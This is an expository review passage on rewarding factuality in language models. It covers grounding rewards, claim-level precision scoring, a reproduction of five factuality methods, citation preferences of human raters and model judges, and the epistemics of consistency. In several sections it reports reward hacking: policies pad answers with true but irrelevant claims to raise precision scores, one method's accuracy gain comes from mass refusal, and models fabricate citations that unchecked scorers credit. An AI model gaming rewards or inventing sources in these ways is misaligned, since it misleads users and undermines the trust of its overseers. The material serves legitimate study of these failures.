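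An earlier experiment by the same team shows that training on well-supported answers can make a model less accurate. Giving a 7-billion-parameter model a retriever raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. Lin and colleagues then trained the model to write without the retriever, using the retrieval-backed biographies as chosen answers and the model's own as rejected ones. Its score without the retriever fell from 39.1 to 23.5, and its errors per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9. When they instead trained it only on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore, its score rose from 39.1 to 41.6.

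Lin and colleagues suspect that the retrieved passages contained facts the model did not know, so training on them encouraged it to state unfamiliar things. The preference labels accurately favored better-supported answers, but the model could still imitate the detail of those answers without having the documents that supported them.

Tamo and colleagues reward evidential support during reinforcement learning on two tasks where the evidence comes with the question: diagnosing heart conditions from intensive care records and answering multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam. The reward gives a weight of 1 each to correct formatting and agreement with a reference answer, and 2 to grounding, their term for support.

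A language inference model scores grounding by comparing the policy's reasoning with one piece of evidence at a time, such as an imaging report or a retrieved document. Each score is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, so it lies between −1 and 1. The reward uses only the score furthest from zero. If three pieces of evidence score 0.9, −0.8 and −0.8, the reward uses 0.9, although the average is about −0.23 and two of the three pieces count strongly against the reasoning. This rule prevents irrelevant documents from diluting a good match, but it can also leave out contrary evidence, as selective quotation does.

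For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8 to 61.6 percent. Its F1@3, which combines precision and recall over its top three diagnoses, rose from 37.0 to 54.5. But the reward included reference answers, so these figures do not show that rewarding support made the model more accurate.

Other comparisons in the same paper suggest that the grounding reward did little for accuracy. Training Llama-3.2-3B on correctness and format alone gave an F1@3 of 57.5. Adding the grounding reward raised average grounding from 0.56 to 0.77 but lowered F1@3 to 54.5. The researchers also trained six models with DPO on pairs ranked only by grounding. The largest gain in F1@3 was about 2 points, for Gemma-3-4B, whose grounding score nearly doubled from 36.3 to 70.8. Some of that gain may have come from imitating stronger models, since the pairs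 mixed answers from several models. On the bar exam, training Llama-3.1-8B with the full reward raised the share of its correct answers that had support from 32.8 to 67.6 percent. The model's accuracy went from 57.3 to 60.7 percent, a change well within the margin of error of about 9 points.

Part of the improvement in grounding may also be specific to the model that measured it. The share of correct and supported diagnoses rose by 5 to 30 points across five models as measured by the inference model used in training, and by 1 to 16 points as measured by a second inference model. Tamo and colleagues attribute the difference to the second model's lack of biomedical training, but a policy that had partly learned the first model's quirks would produce the same pattern.

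They do acknowledge that evidence can support a wrong answer. Their classification of answers has a category for this, "grounded error", and they warn that the reward does not verify the evidence.

A reward model can also read the documents directly, without extracting claims. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, in *RAGferee* (2025), trained Bradley-Terry reward models on 4,000 response pairs made from an existing question-answering dataset. When the documents contained the answer, the chosen response was relevant and agreed with them. When the answer was missing, the chosen response said so and the rejected one tried to answer anyway.

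On a test of 2,000 pairs, their best model preferred the right response 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 59.7 percent for the best earlier reward model of the same type and 50 percent for chance. When the researchers trained models without the documents or the accuracy labels that depended on them, the models scored only 52 to 57 percent. The models differed most on unanswerable questions. One general-purpose reward model preferred the response admitting that the question couldn't be answered in just 8 percent of these pairs, compared with 82 percent for the best retrieval-trained model. Ordinary preference training had evidently taught the general-purpose model to prefer an unsupported answer to no answer.

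A second benchmark, also intended for retrieval settings, gave the opposite ranking. The best general-purpose model scored 74.1 percent, and still scored 70.0 percent when Coman and colleagues removed the documents. Of their own models, the one that did best on the first test scored 61.5 percent with the documents and 67.9 percent without them. They suspect that many of the benchmark's documents are irrelevant or unhelpful. A high score can therefore come from general preferences about text, so it is weak evidence that a reward model checks whether the documents support a response.

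### Padding with true statements

Claim-level scoring was long too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every answer the policy writes. Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore's average time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. They then used it in this reward:

R = S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μw

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, w is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. For their main model, Chen and colleagues set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1.

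An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 has a precision term of 15/21, or 0.71. Adding ten supported claims that are irrelevant to the question raises the term to 25/31, or 0.81, though the five unsupported claims remain and the reader learns nothing more about the subject. Most of this increase would occur without the added 1 in the denominator, since ordinary precision also rises, from 0.75 to 0.83. The relevance term can offset the increase only if the judge changes its verdict, and then by at most 0.1. Adding twelve irrelevant claims instead of ten raises the precision term by 0.104, which is more than the relevance term can offset.

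Chen and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then added many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of the three terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

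| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that it had inflated both precision and detail with general statements that were correct but less relevant. The relevance term largely fixed this and lowered precision only slightly, but the problem returned when they gave detail more weight.

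Their main result is a gain of 23.1 points in precision with no loss of general quality, both measured by automatic judges. The evaluation and the training reward used different models to extract and verify claims, which gives some protection against a policy that exploits one verifier's systematic errors. But both follow the VeriScore procedure, and the study has no human validation.

### Reproducing five methods

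In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for making language models more factual: FLAME, Chen and colleagues' method (which they call FactGRPO), KnowRL, FactAlign and FAITH. FactAlign derives labels for whole answers and individual sentences from SAFE scores, then trains on those labels. FAITH is meant as a general method but trains on questions with short answers. It relies partly on how consistently the model answers a question.

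The team could not fully reproduce any of the published results using each method's original setup. FLAME improved biographies by 2.6 points over ordinary preference training, about half the published gain, and its win rate on general instructions was 37.7 percent, compared with the published 51.2 percent. FactAlign's released model did better than its starting point, but the team's retrained version did worse. FAITH's gains appeared on two of four datasets.

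KnowRL's published gain on SimpleQA reappeared, but only because the accuracy metric ignores refusals. The released model refused 93 percent of the 500 questions. Its accuracy rose from 2.00 to 5.71 percent even though its correct answers fell from nine to two.

The team then used each of the five methods to train the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results using VeriScore with web search. One set of prompts asked for biographies, and the other, Alpaca-Fact, contained varied factual instructions. The table shows precision before and after the team filtered out supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt.

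| Model | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision, before → after filter (%) | Alpaca-Fact precision, before → after filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.0 | 35.1 → 28.3 | 61.8 → 49.1 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8 → 29.4 | 62.1 → 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3 → 28.4 | 59.8 → 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1 → 23.7 | 58.2 → 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2 → 30.1 | 62.4 → 47.1 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4 → 37.2 | 10.1 → 9.7 |

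No method improved substantially on the base model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because it answered them in a few words. The only other significant gain was on biographies, where FactGRPO raised the combined precision and recall score after filtering by 0.017. That gain disappeared when the team recalculated K with FactGRPO's own answers included. On short questions, no method was significantly more accurate than the base model, and on TruthfulQA FAITH lost about 25 points and FactGRPO about 18. Methods trained on fresh answers from the policy performed about as well as those trained on pairs collected beforehand.

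These results do not refute the published gains, because the training was much smaller in scale and a full-length run might well do better. The comparison covers four English datasets and one model with 8 billion parameters. The team trained small add-on modules instead of all the model's weights, and ran each method only once. FactGRPO got 400 training steps, about 11 percent of the original number. In the test that followed its original setup, precision rose by 2.8 points on Alpaca-Fact and 1.1 on biographies, about one tenth of the gains Chen and colleagues reported.

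The findings about scoring depend less on the training budget. FactGRPO's reward can be very high for filler, the supported but irrelevant claims described earlier. When prompted for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model generated a statement that it had no information about him and a description of what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93.

The reward clearly favours filler, but the experiment does not show that training on it increased filler. About 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, the bottom of the range for methods that give long answers, so the others produced at least as much without this reward. For methods that give long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact.

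Changing the evidence had a larger effect than any of the training methods. When the team checked the same biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points, from 35.1 to 14.0 percent for the base model. The biographies were the same, so their truth cannot have changed. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while web search supported nearly everything that Wikipedia did, which is the pattern expected when Wikipedia's evidence is incomplete. The switch also moved FactGRPO from slightly below the base model to significantly above it.

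To test the entailment judgements, two members of the team independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They judged each claim only on the retrieved evidence. Both decided that 24 of the items were not claims. They agreed on 78 percent of the claims that both labelled for web support. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted and 65 percent of those it rejected.

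VeriScore's main error is therefore rejecting claims that the evidence supports. Suppose it accepts 35 claims out of 100, and the audit's rates apply to all of them. The evidence would then support about 34 of the accepted claims and about 23 of the 65 rejected ones, or 57 percent of the total. This is a rough illustration, because the audit deliberately balanced accepted and rejected claims, and its rates leave out the harder cases on which the annotators disagreed. A policy trained on such verdicts would often lose reward for making supported claims.

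The relevance filter had a similar bias. It was right about 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed, so the drops in precision after filtering probably overstate the amount of filler.

The 97 percent figure is the share of accepted claims that the evidence supports, but the annotators did not check whether the evidence was true. If one in ten of the supporting pages were wrong, about 87 percent of accepted claims would be supported by an accurate page.

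## Citations as a proxy

A scorer that has only the answer can't check whether a source supports it, but it can detect whether the answer cites anything. Careful writers tend to give their sources, so citations often accompany truth, and rewarding them looks like a simple substitute for rewarding support. But a language model can easily earn that reward by citing a work that doesn't support the claim or doesn't exist.

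### What makes a citation good

"Citation quality" covers several properties, and an answer's citations can have some without the others. The cited work may exist, it may state the claim, and it may be reliable, in the earlier sense of stating only true things. If all three hold, the claim is true. The citations can also be numerous, varied and well formatted, but these properties don't guarantee that the claim is true.

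| Property | Can a text-only scorer observe it? |
|---|---|
| The work exists | No, though it may remember a well-known work |
| The work states the claim | No, though it may remember a well-known passage |
| The work is reliable | No, though it may remember the source's reputation |
| The citations are numerous | Yes |
| The citations are varied | Yes |
| The citations are well formatted | Yes |

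The false answer about *Cry Pretty* cited the RIAA's certification database, which exists and is presumably reliable but gives a different date. A fan page with the wrong date would exist and support the claim but be unreliable. An invented magazine article would not exist, so it could not be reliable or support the claim. A policy could format all three citations equally well, so a scorer that sees only the text would have little basis for telling them apart.

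Even whether a cited work exists can be hard to check. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counted a citation as real if it gave the wrong year for a real work, but as fabricated if it paired a real title with another work's authors, because no such work exists. On a sample of 50 citations, an automatic search of bibliographic and legal databases agreed with human labels only 46 percent of the time. A missing record can mean that the work does not exist or that the databases do not cover it.

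A scorer can also detect which sentences have a citation. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair needed a citation more. The best of 11 language models matched the human choice 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance. Most of the models favored sentences that Wikipedia's editors had tagged "citation needed". Llama 70B chose these 75 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people. Ando and Harada attribute the difference to the models' training data. A scorer built on such a model could reward citations for appearing where Wikipedia's editors would want them, whether or not the cited works support the claims.

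### What raters reward

A reward model learns the value of a citation from raters' choices. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected such choices from the public, gathering 12,652 votes in seven weeks. On their website, a user asked a question, two anonymous models with web search answered it, and the user could vote for the better answer. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model with added terms for features of the answers, so that each coefficient measures how much a feature contributes to an answer's score. The coefficient was 0.21 for the number of citations and 0.33 for length.

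For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to split the answers into claims and read the page cited for each one. The model labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On the study's normalised scale, a one-unit lead in either kind of citation would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest to about 57 percent. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

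This regression has the same form as a Bradley-Terry reward model. A reward model trained on these votes, with these features as inputs, would therefore learn to reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one. For some of the irrelevant citations, the cited page covered a related topic, and for others, the answer went slightly beyond what the page said. A user could have noticed this only by opening the page and comparing it with the claim.

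But the coefficients are correlations. Longer answers have room for more citations, and a model that finds more sources may also write a better answer. An irrelevant citation can accompany a true claim, so users who preferred these answers were not necessarily choosing false ones. The votes are also subjective. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68 percent of the time, excluding ties.

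Users did not clearly prefer more reliable sources either. They tended to prefer answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, and to disfavour answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's articles are often too broad for the question or too old for questions about current events.

Researchers who judged scientific answers showed a different pattern. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a platform on which 102 researchers chose between pairs of answers with citations. They measured the variety of an answer's citations with the Shannon diversity index:

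D = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different works give a diversity of 2, while four citations to the same work give 0.

The researchers preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. A one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's lead in citation variety raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in its lead in number of citations lowered that chance by 3.5 points. The age of the cited works had no significant effect.

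Hou and colleagues found effects in the same directions in ResearchQA, a smaller set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level expertise. Having more varied citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 percentage points, while having more citations lowered it by 6.5. The annotators also penalised answers by 10.1 points when their numbered citations did not match the reference list.

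The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of the number of citations while holding their diversity fixed. Suppose one answer cites four works once each and another cites the same four works twice each. Both have a diversity of 2, but the second has twice as many citations. The negative coefficient means that researchers disliked this kind of repetition. An answer that cites eight different works has more citations and more diversity, and the two effects work in opposite directions.

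The answers also came from different kinds of systems. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same retrieved documents, so an extra citation brought in no new evidence. Search Arena's models ran their own searches, so the number of citations may partly reflect how much they found. One of them, Sonar Pro, won 63.9 percent of its comparisons with a large allowance for search results and 57.6 percent with a medium one.

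The raters and their questions differed too. SciArena's raters were researchers who could open the cited sources. Search Arena's users asked about anything they liked, and fewer than one in five of their questions were simple factual lookups. Neither analysis measured whether the preferred answers were true, so a reward model trained on either set could learn raters' citation preferences without learning which claims are correct.

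### What model judges reward

Developers often replace human raters with language models. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena pairs to four language models, which saw only the text and could not open any source. Only one, Skywork-Critic, was trained specifically as a reward model. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer increases by one standard deviation.

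| Scorer | Variety of citations | Number of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four judges valued variety in citations roughly three to four times as much as the researchers did. They disagreed about the number of citations, which Skywork-Critic penalised far more than the researchers did. Developers therefore cannot assume that every reward model scores an answer higher for each additional citation. Llama, Gemma and Qwen also favoured longer answers, by 9 to 11 points, while Skywork-Critic and the researchers showed no significant preference.

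On ResearchQA, none of the judges significantly penalised mismatches between the numbered citations and the reference list. A reader can find such a mismatch without opening any source, so lack of access to the sources does not explain this result.

Hou and colleagues also altered citations directly, using the ResearchQA pairs. They picked one answer from each pair at random and edited its reference list without changing the text of the answer. They tried four edits:

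- replacing each publication year with a year in the future
- replacing each year with a wrong year from the past
- shuffling the words within each title
- swapping the web addresses among the references, so that titles no longer matched their links

Changing the years and titles lowered every judge's preference for the edited answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the addresses lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant only for Gemma and Skywork-Critic.

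The judges evidently respond to the reference list, but they don't seem to assess whether the works are real. A judge that did would penalise future years most, because no work can already have been published in a future year. All four penalised wrong past years more than future ones, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. They may have memorised when some of the works appeared, or the random past years may have made the lists look out of date. Swapping addresses had the smallest effect, even though it would most hinder a reader who wanted to check a claim.

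These edits damaged existing citations. A reference-stuffing test instead appends references to an otherwise unchanged answer and measures whether its score rises. This separates the effect of the references from the quality of the answer. A regression on finished answers can only approximate that separation.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used the same approach to compare how much errors and style lower a score. When they changed one important fact in each of a model's answers, the model's score from GPT-4o mini fell by 13 percent. When they instead had the answers rewritten in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the facts, the score fell by 96 percent. If a judge deducts so little for a false statement, attractive references could easily offset the deduction.

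Citations can also influence a model that reads them in a question. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that pair true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. They tested seven models on these prompts and on the same claims without citations. Another language model then used the known labels to mark each response as hallucinated or not. The benchmark measures errors in models' answers, not the scores a reward model would assign.

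Fabricated citations attached to true claims raised the error rate of all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, they reduced errors in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, increased them in Phi-4 Mini and two Gemma models, and made no significant difference to DeepSeek V3.2. The prestige of the cited journal had no consistent effect on any model.

Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors on true claims to the authority of the citation. But a model that deferred to authority should be more willing to accept a true claim when a citation appears to back it. Suspicion of the citation explains some of the results better. Llama, Claude and GPT made fewer errors on false claims when a fabricated citation was present, and they also had the three largest increases in errors on true claims. Both changes would result if an unfamiliar citation made these models more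 likely to reject any claim.

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so fabrication alone can't explain the errors. For general knowledge, though, the "real" citations referred to works in other fields, because the source data had no suitable ones. If text-only judges react similarly, a citation could lower the score of a true answer as well as raise the score of a false one.

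### Testing for fabrication

If raters or reward models give credit for sources without checking them, training should push a policy towards answers that look sourced. A policy with no real source to cite could earn credit by inventing one. This would be reward hacking in Skalse and colleagues' sense, with citations as the proxy. To test this, Naboulsi registered predictions and an analysis plan before querying any model.

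The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 were about obscure works with fewer than 50 citations, and 100 had no correct citation. To build this last group, Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and rejected any candidate that might match a real work.

Twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of models, answered the questions. They came from three families, two based on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2. Each family had four checkpoints: a base model trained only to predict text, a version that had also learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), a version that had then gone through DPO, and the final release. Naboulsi calls all but the base models post-trained.

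Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One gave the question alone, and another asked for at least two academic citations. A third told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth, a length control, did not mention sources and asked for a thorough answer about as long as the citation prompt would produce. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and answers without citations counted as not fabricated.

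| Share of answers with a fabricated citation | Question alone | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Post-trained models fabricated more than twice as often when the prompt asked for citations. Length does not explain the increase, because the fabrication rate in the length control was only about 45 percent, about 28 points lower than with the citation prompt.

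The low rates for base models don't show that they cite more carefully, because only 5 to 21 percent of their answers contained any citation, and they mostly gave none even when Naboulsi asked for sources. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of three checkpoints Naboulsi added later, was an exception. Its fabrication rate rose from 48 to 72 percent when the prompt asked for citations, and Naboulsi does not know why it behaved like a post-trained model. With all fifteen checkpoints included, the rate for post-trained models rose from 35 to 75 percent, almost the same increase as before.

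Part of the increase comes from models citing more, because each extra citation is another chance for a fabrication. Across the fifteen checkpoints, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication by 6.8 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Holding the number of citations fixed reduced that figure to 2.3, but this adjustment does not cleanly separate the two effects, because the request causes the extra citations.

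The measurements are also rough. Naboulsi's registered procedure accepted every citation that the databases matched to a real work, but only 12 of 20 matches checked by hand were correct, so Naboulsi had a language model with web search re-examine 6,852 matches. Without this correction, the rise in post-trained models is from 32 to 57 percent, and the gap between the citation prompt and the length control is 13 points instead of 28.

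In the same hand check, for which Naboulsi alone labelled 150 citations, the procedure caught 78 percent of the fabricated ones. Partway through the study, the language model also became more likely to label citations as fabricated, though tests found no sign that the change affected some training stages more than others. The comparisons between prompts and between stages are therefore more trustworthy than the individual percentages.

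One of the registered predictions failed. Naboulsi had expected that during training, fabrication would rise most steeply for questions about obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. The rate for these questions did rise, from 5 percent in base models to 57 percent in final releases, but it rose about as fast for well-known works. Each further stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication for obscure works by a factor 1.09 times that for well-known works, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.21. With fifteen checkpoints, the figure was 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction.

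The original study had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the registered size, so its result alone would be weak evidence. The chance rose to 83 percent with fifteen checkpoints, which makes the second result more informative. Naboulsi counts the failed prediction against the reward-hacking account, but the prediction does not clearly follow from that account. A scorer that cannot check citations gives an invented one the same credit whether the question concerns a famous case or an obscure paper, so it could produce the broad rise Naboulsi observed.

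The timing of the rise is a bigger problem for an explanation based on preference training. The odds of fabrication were 10 times higher than in base models after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times higher both after DPO and in the final release. Most of the increase therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate example answers without any reward for preferred ones.

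Naboulsi also tested whether a simple scorer would favour the models that fabricate more. The test used a small preference model trained on answers from the Llama-based families, with only surface features as input (the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and venues looked). It chose the final version of OLMo 2's answer over the base version's 86 percent of the time.

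The number of citations explains nearly all of this preference. The OLMo base model cited something in 5 percent of its answers and the final version in 76 percent. In the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 52 percent, and 856 of those pairs were ties. The other features contributed almost nothing, so the experiment does not show that realistic-looking references mislead a scorer. None of the twelve checkpoints had been trained against this preference model. A real reward model might behave differently, as Skywork-Critic's strong preference for fewer citations suggests.

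### Reward, instruction-following or guessing

The reward explanation has some support. Search Arena's users favoured answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones, and a reward model trained on such votes could pass that preference on to a policy. In Naboulsi's three model families, the average number of citations per answer rose from 0.8–0.9 after supervised fine-tuning to 1.3–1.4 after DPO, as it would if the preference data favoured citing. But this study did not vary the reward, and the DPO data could have encouraged citations indirectly, for instance by favouring longer or more thorough answers.

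Instruction-following explains more of the pattern. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, so a model told to give two citations gives two, whether or not it has real ones. Base models often don't follow such instructions. This accounts for the large effect of the prompt, for the rise after supervised fine-tuning, and for its similar size on obscure and well-known works. The length control does not test this explanation, because a model can write a long answer without inventing anything. The Qwen base model would also fit if its earlier training had included many examples of instructions and answers, but that is speculation.

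A model may invent a source instead of admitting that it has none. Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute such hallucinations partly to missing knowledge and partly to training and tests that reward guessing. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct citation and 0 for either a wrong one or an admission of ignorance. A model with a probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess whenever p is above 0. If the grader instead deducts k points for a wrong citation, the model should guess only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a deduction of 3 points, that threshold is 75 percent.

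A text-only scorer creates a stronger incentive to guess than the grader in this example. When the grader has the answer key, a model with a 5 percent chance of naming the right source gets 0.05 points on average. If the scorer gives 1 point for anything that looks like a citation, the same model gets 1 point every time. The incentive to guess overlaps with the reward explanation, but it can arise even when graders check every answer, as long as they give a blank answer the same score as a wrong one.

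The same weights produced every answer, so missing knowledge alone cannot explain the effect of the prompts. The share of answers with any citation fell from 68 percent for the question alone to 32 percent when the prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The models could evidently withhold citations when a prompt encouraged it. Access to sources does not always solve the problem. Naboulsi cites a study in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time even though they searched a case-law database.

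A probe of an 8-billion-parameter model in the study suggests that the network contains some information about whether a citation is real. Naboulsi trained the probe on the model's internal activations while it processed real and fabricated citations, then tested it on citations from other questions. It scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.43, indistinguishable from chance.

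The successful probe may be detecting how familiar a title or name is, so it does not show that the model represents the source as invented. But it suggests that training could teach a model to cite less when this signal is weak, and that a reward model built on a similar network might learn to recognise some fabricated citations if its developers supplied checked examples.

Instruction-following is the best explanation so far for the sudden rise when a prompt asks for sources. The incentive to guess plausibly explains why the models comply by inventing sources. Unchecked rewards may add to both, but Naboulsi's results do not establish this.

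Naboulsi points out that separating the explanations requires an experiment that changes the reward. Researchers could train three copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts for the same number of steps, varying only the reward for citations. One copy would earn credit for every citation, another only for citations that someone had verified, and the third for none. If unchecked credit causes fabrication, the copy that earns it should fabricate more than the copy with no citation reward, even on prompts that do not ask for sources. If instruction-following is the main cause, those two copies should fabricate at similar rates when a prompt does ask for sources.

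The researchers could reward a further copy for admitting that it has no source. If the incentive to guess matters, this copy should invent fewer citations even though it has learned no new facts. To measure the effect of missing knowledge, they could train another copy on some of the obscure works and see whether fabrication falls on questions about those works but not on others. Because most of the rise in Naboulsi's models came before DPO, they would also have to vary the supervised fine-tuning, for example by training one copy on answers with verified citations and another on answers with unchecked ones.

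## When consistency is evidence of truth

A scorer that cannot open sources can still compare statements. It can search an answer for contradictions, or collect several answers to the same question and see whether they match. People call all of this consistency, but the word covers four different relations between statements, some of which are much stronger evidence of truth than others.

### Four kinds of consistency

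Statements are consistent if they could all be true together. Suppose an answer says that *Cry Pretty* first went Gold on October 23, 2018, and later says that this happened on November 23. At least one date must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Now suppose the October date is correct, and the policy changes it to November to remove the contradiction. The answer becomes consistent, but it now contains two false statements instead of one. The policy could also add that the record label announced the award that evening and held a party the next day, and the answer would still be consistent even if all of it were false.

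Statements are coherent if they make one another more probable. The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave a definition along these lines in 1946, requiring each statement to be more probable given all the others than it was before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three statements about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. None of these follows logically from the other two, but any two make the third more likely. "John owns a gun" and "Paris is in France" are consistent but not coherent, because neither makes the other more likely. *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* (Roche, 2013) treats consistency as necessary for coherence but not sufficient.

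Sample agreement means that one model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. The samples all come from the same weights, so a model that has learned a false date may give it every time, which is a self-consistent error. Agreement between independent sources is different because their mistakes have separate causes, as when two clerks each read the original certificate. Probability theory gives a strong argument for trusting this kind of agreement.

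### The witness argument

Suppose three witnesses each say whether the album went Gold in October. Each is right 70 percent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, and they make their mistakes independently. Before anyone speaks, the claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, all three say yes with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. If it is false, they all say yes with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. Once all three have said yes, the probability that the claim is true is therefore

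0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93

If two of the witnesses just repeat the first, all three share the same errors, so the two extra reports add nothing and the probability stays at 0.70. In the table, only one assumption changes at a time.

| Three witnesses who all say yes | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 70% of the time, even prior | 0.93 |
| Two always repeat the first | 0.70 |
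| 50% chance that two repeat the first, otherwise independent | 0.76 |
| Each right 50% of the time | 0.50 |
| Each right 30% of the time | 0.07 |
| Claim had only a 10% chance of being true beforehand | 0.59 |

The argument therefore requires independent errors, witnesses who do better than chance, and a prior that reflects how often such claims are true. Independence here means that once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report doesn't help us predict another's. The reports can still be related, since good witnesses agree because they saw the same event.

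Agreement is stronger evidence of truth when there are many ways to be wrong, because scattered errors rarely match. Lewis compared a chance match between false witnesses to repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a very large number. Suppose each witness picks one of eleven equally likely dates, is right 70 percent of the time, and spreads the errors evenly over the other ten. Three matching answers are then right more than 99 percent of the time. If the witnesses are right only 20 percent of the time, three matching answers are still right about 61 percent of the time. But if a shared misconception leads these weaker witnesses to make all their errors on the same wrong date, their three matching answers are right less than 2 percent of the time.

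### Coherence without contact with the world

Philosophers have debated the value of coherence as evidence mainly when discussing coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by fitting with other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two traditional objections. The isolation objection is that the fit among a system's parts is internal, so it is no guide to the world outside. The alternative systems objection is that any coherent system probably has rivals that are just as coherent and contradict it. The October and November stories about *Cry Pretty* are a small example. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that come from observation, so justification no longer depends on coherence alone.

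Philosophers have disagreed about whether those beliefs need any credibility at the start. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement among independent witnesses can establish a claim even if no witness has any credibility alone, which Lewis had denied. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) generalises Michael Huemer's proof that Lewis was right, given the usual probabilistic definition of independence. The row for witnesses who are right half the time shows why, since each of their reports multiplies the odds of the claim by 1, and so no number of reports changes the odds.

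BonJour has defenders. Huemer later rejected the definition of independence in his own proof, and Roche suggests that BonJour meant only that a single report leaves the claim with a probability of 50 percent. But on Roche's reading the witnesses have credibility, because a report like that can be very good evidence. If a claim starts at 1 percent and one report raises it to 50 percent, a second independent report of the same quality raises it to 99 percent.

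Olsson also points out that a good novel may be more coherent than reality. Lewis had made the same point about witnesses who invent a story together, whose agreement would be no evidence that the story is true. This matters for a text-only reward model because a single policy writes every sentence of an answer. The policy can choose each sentence to fit the last, so the answer's coherence is more like a novel's than like agreement between separate witnesses.

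### Klein and Warfield's argument

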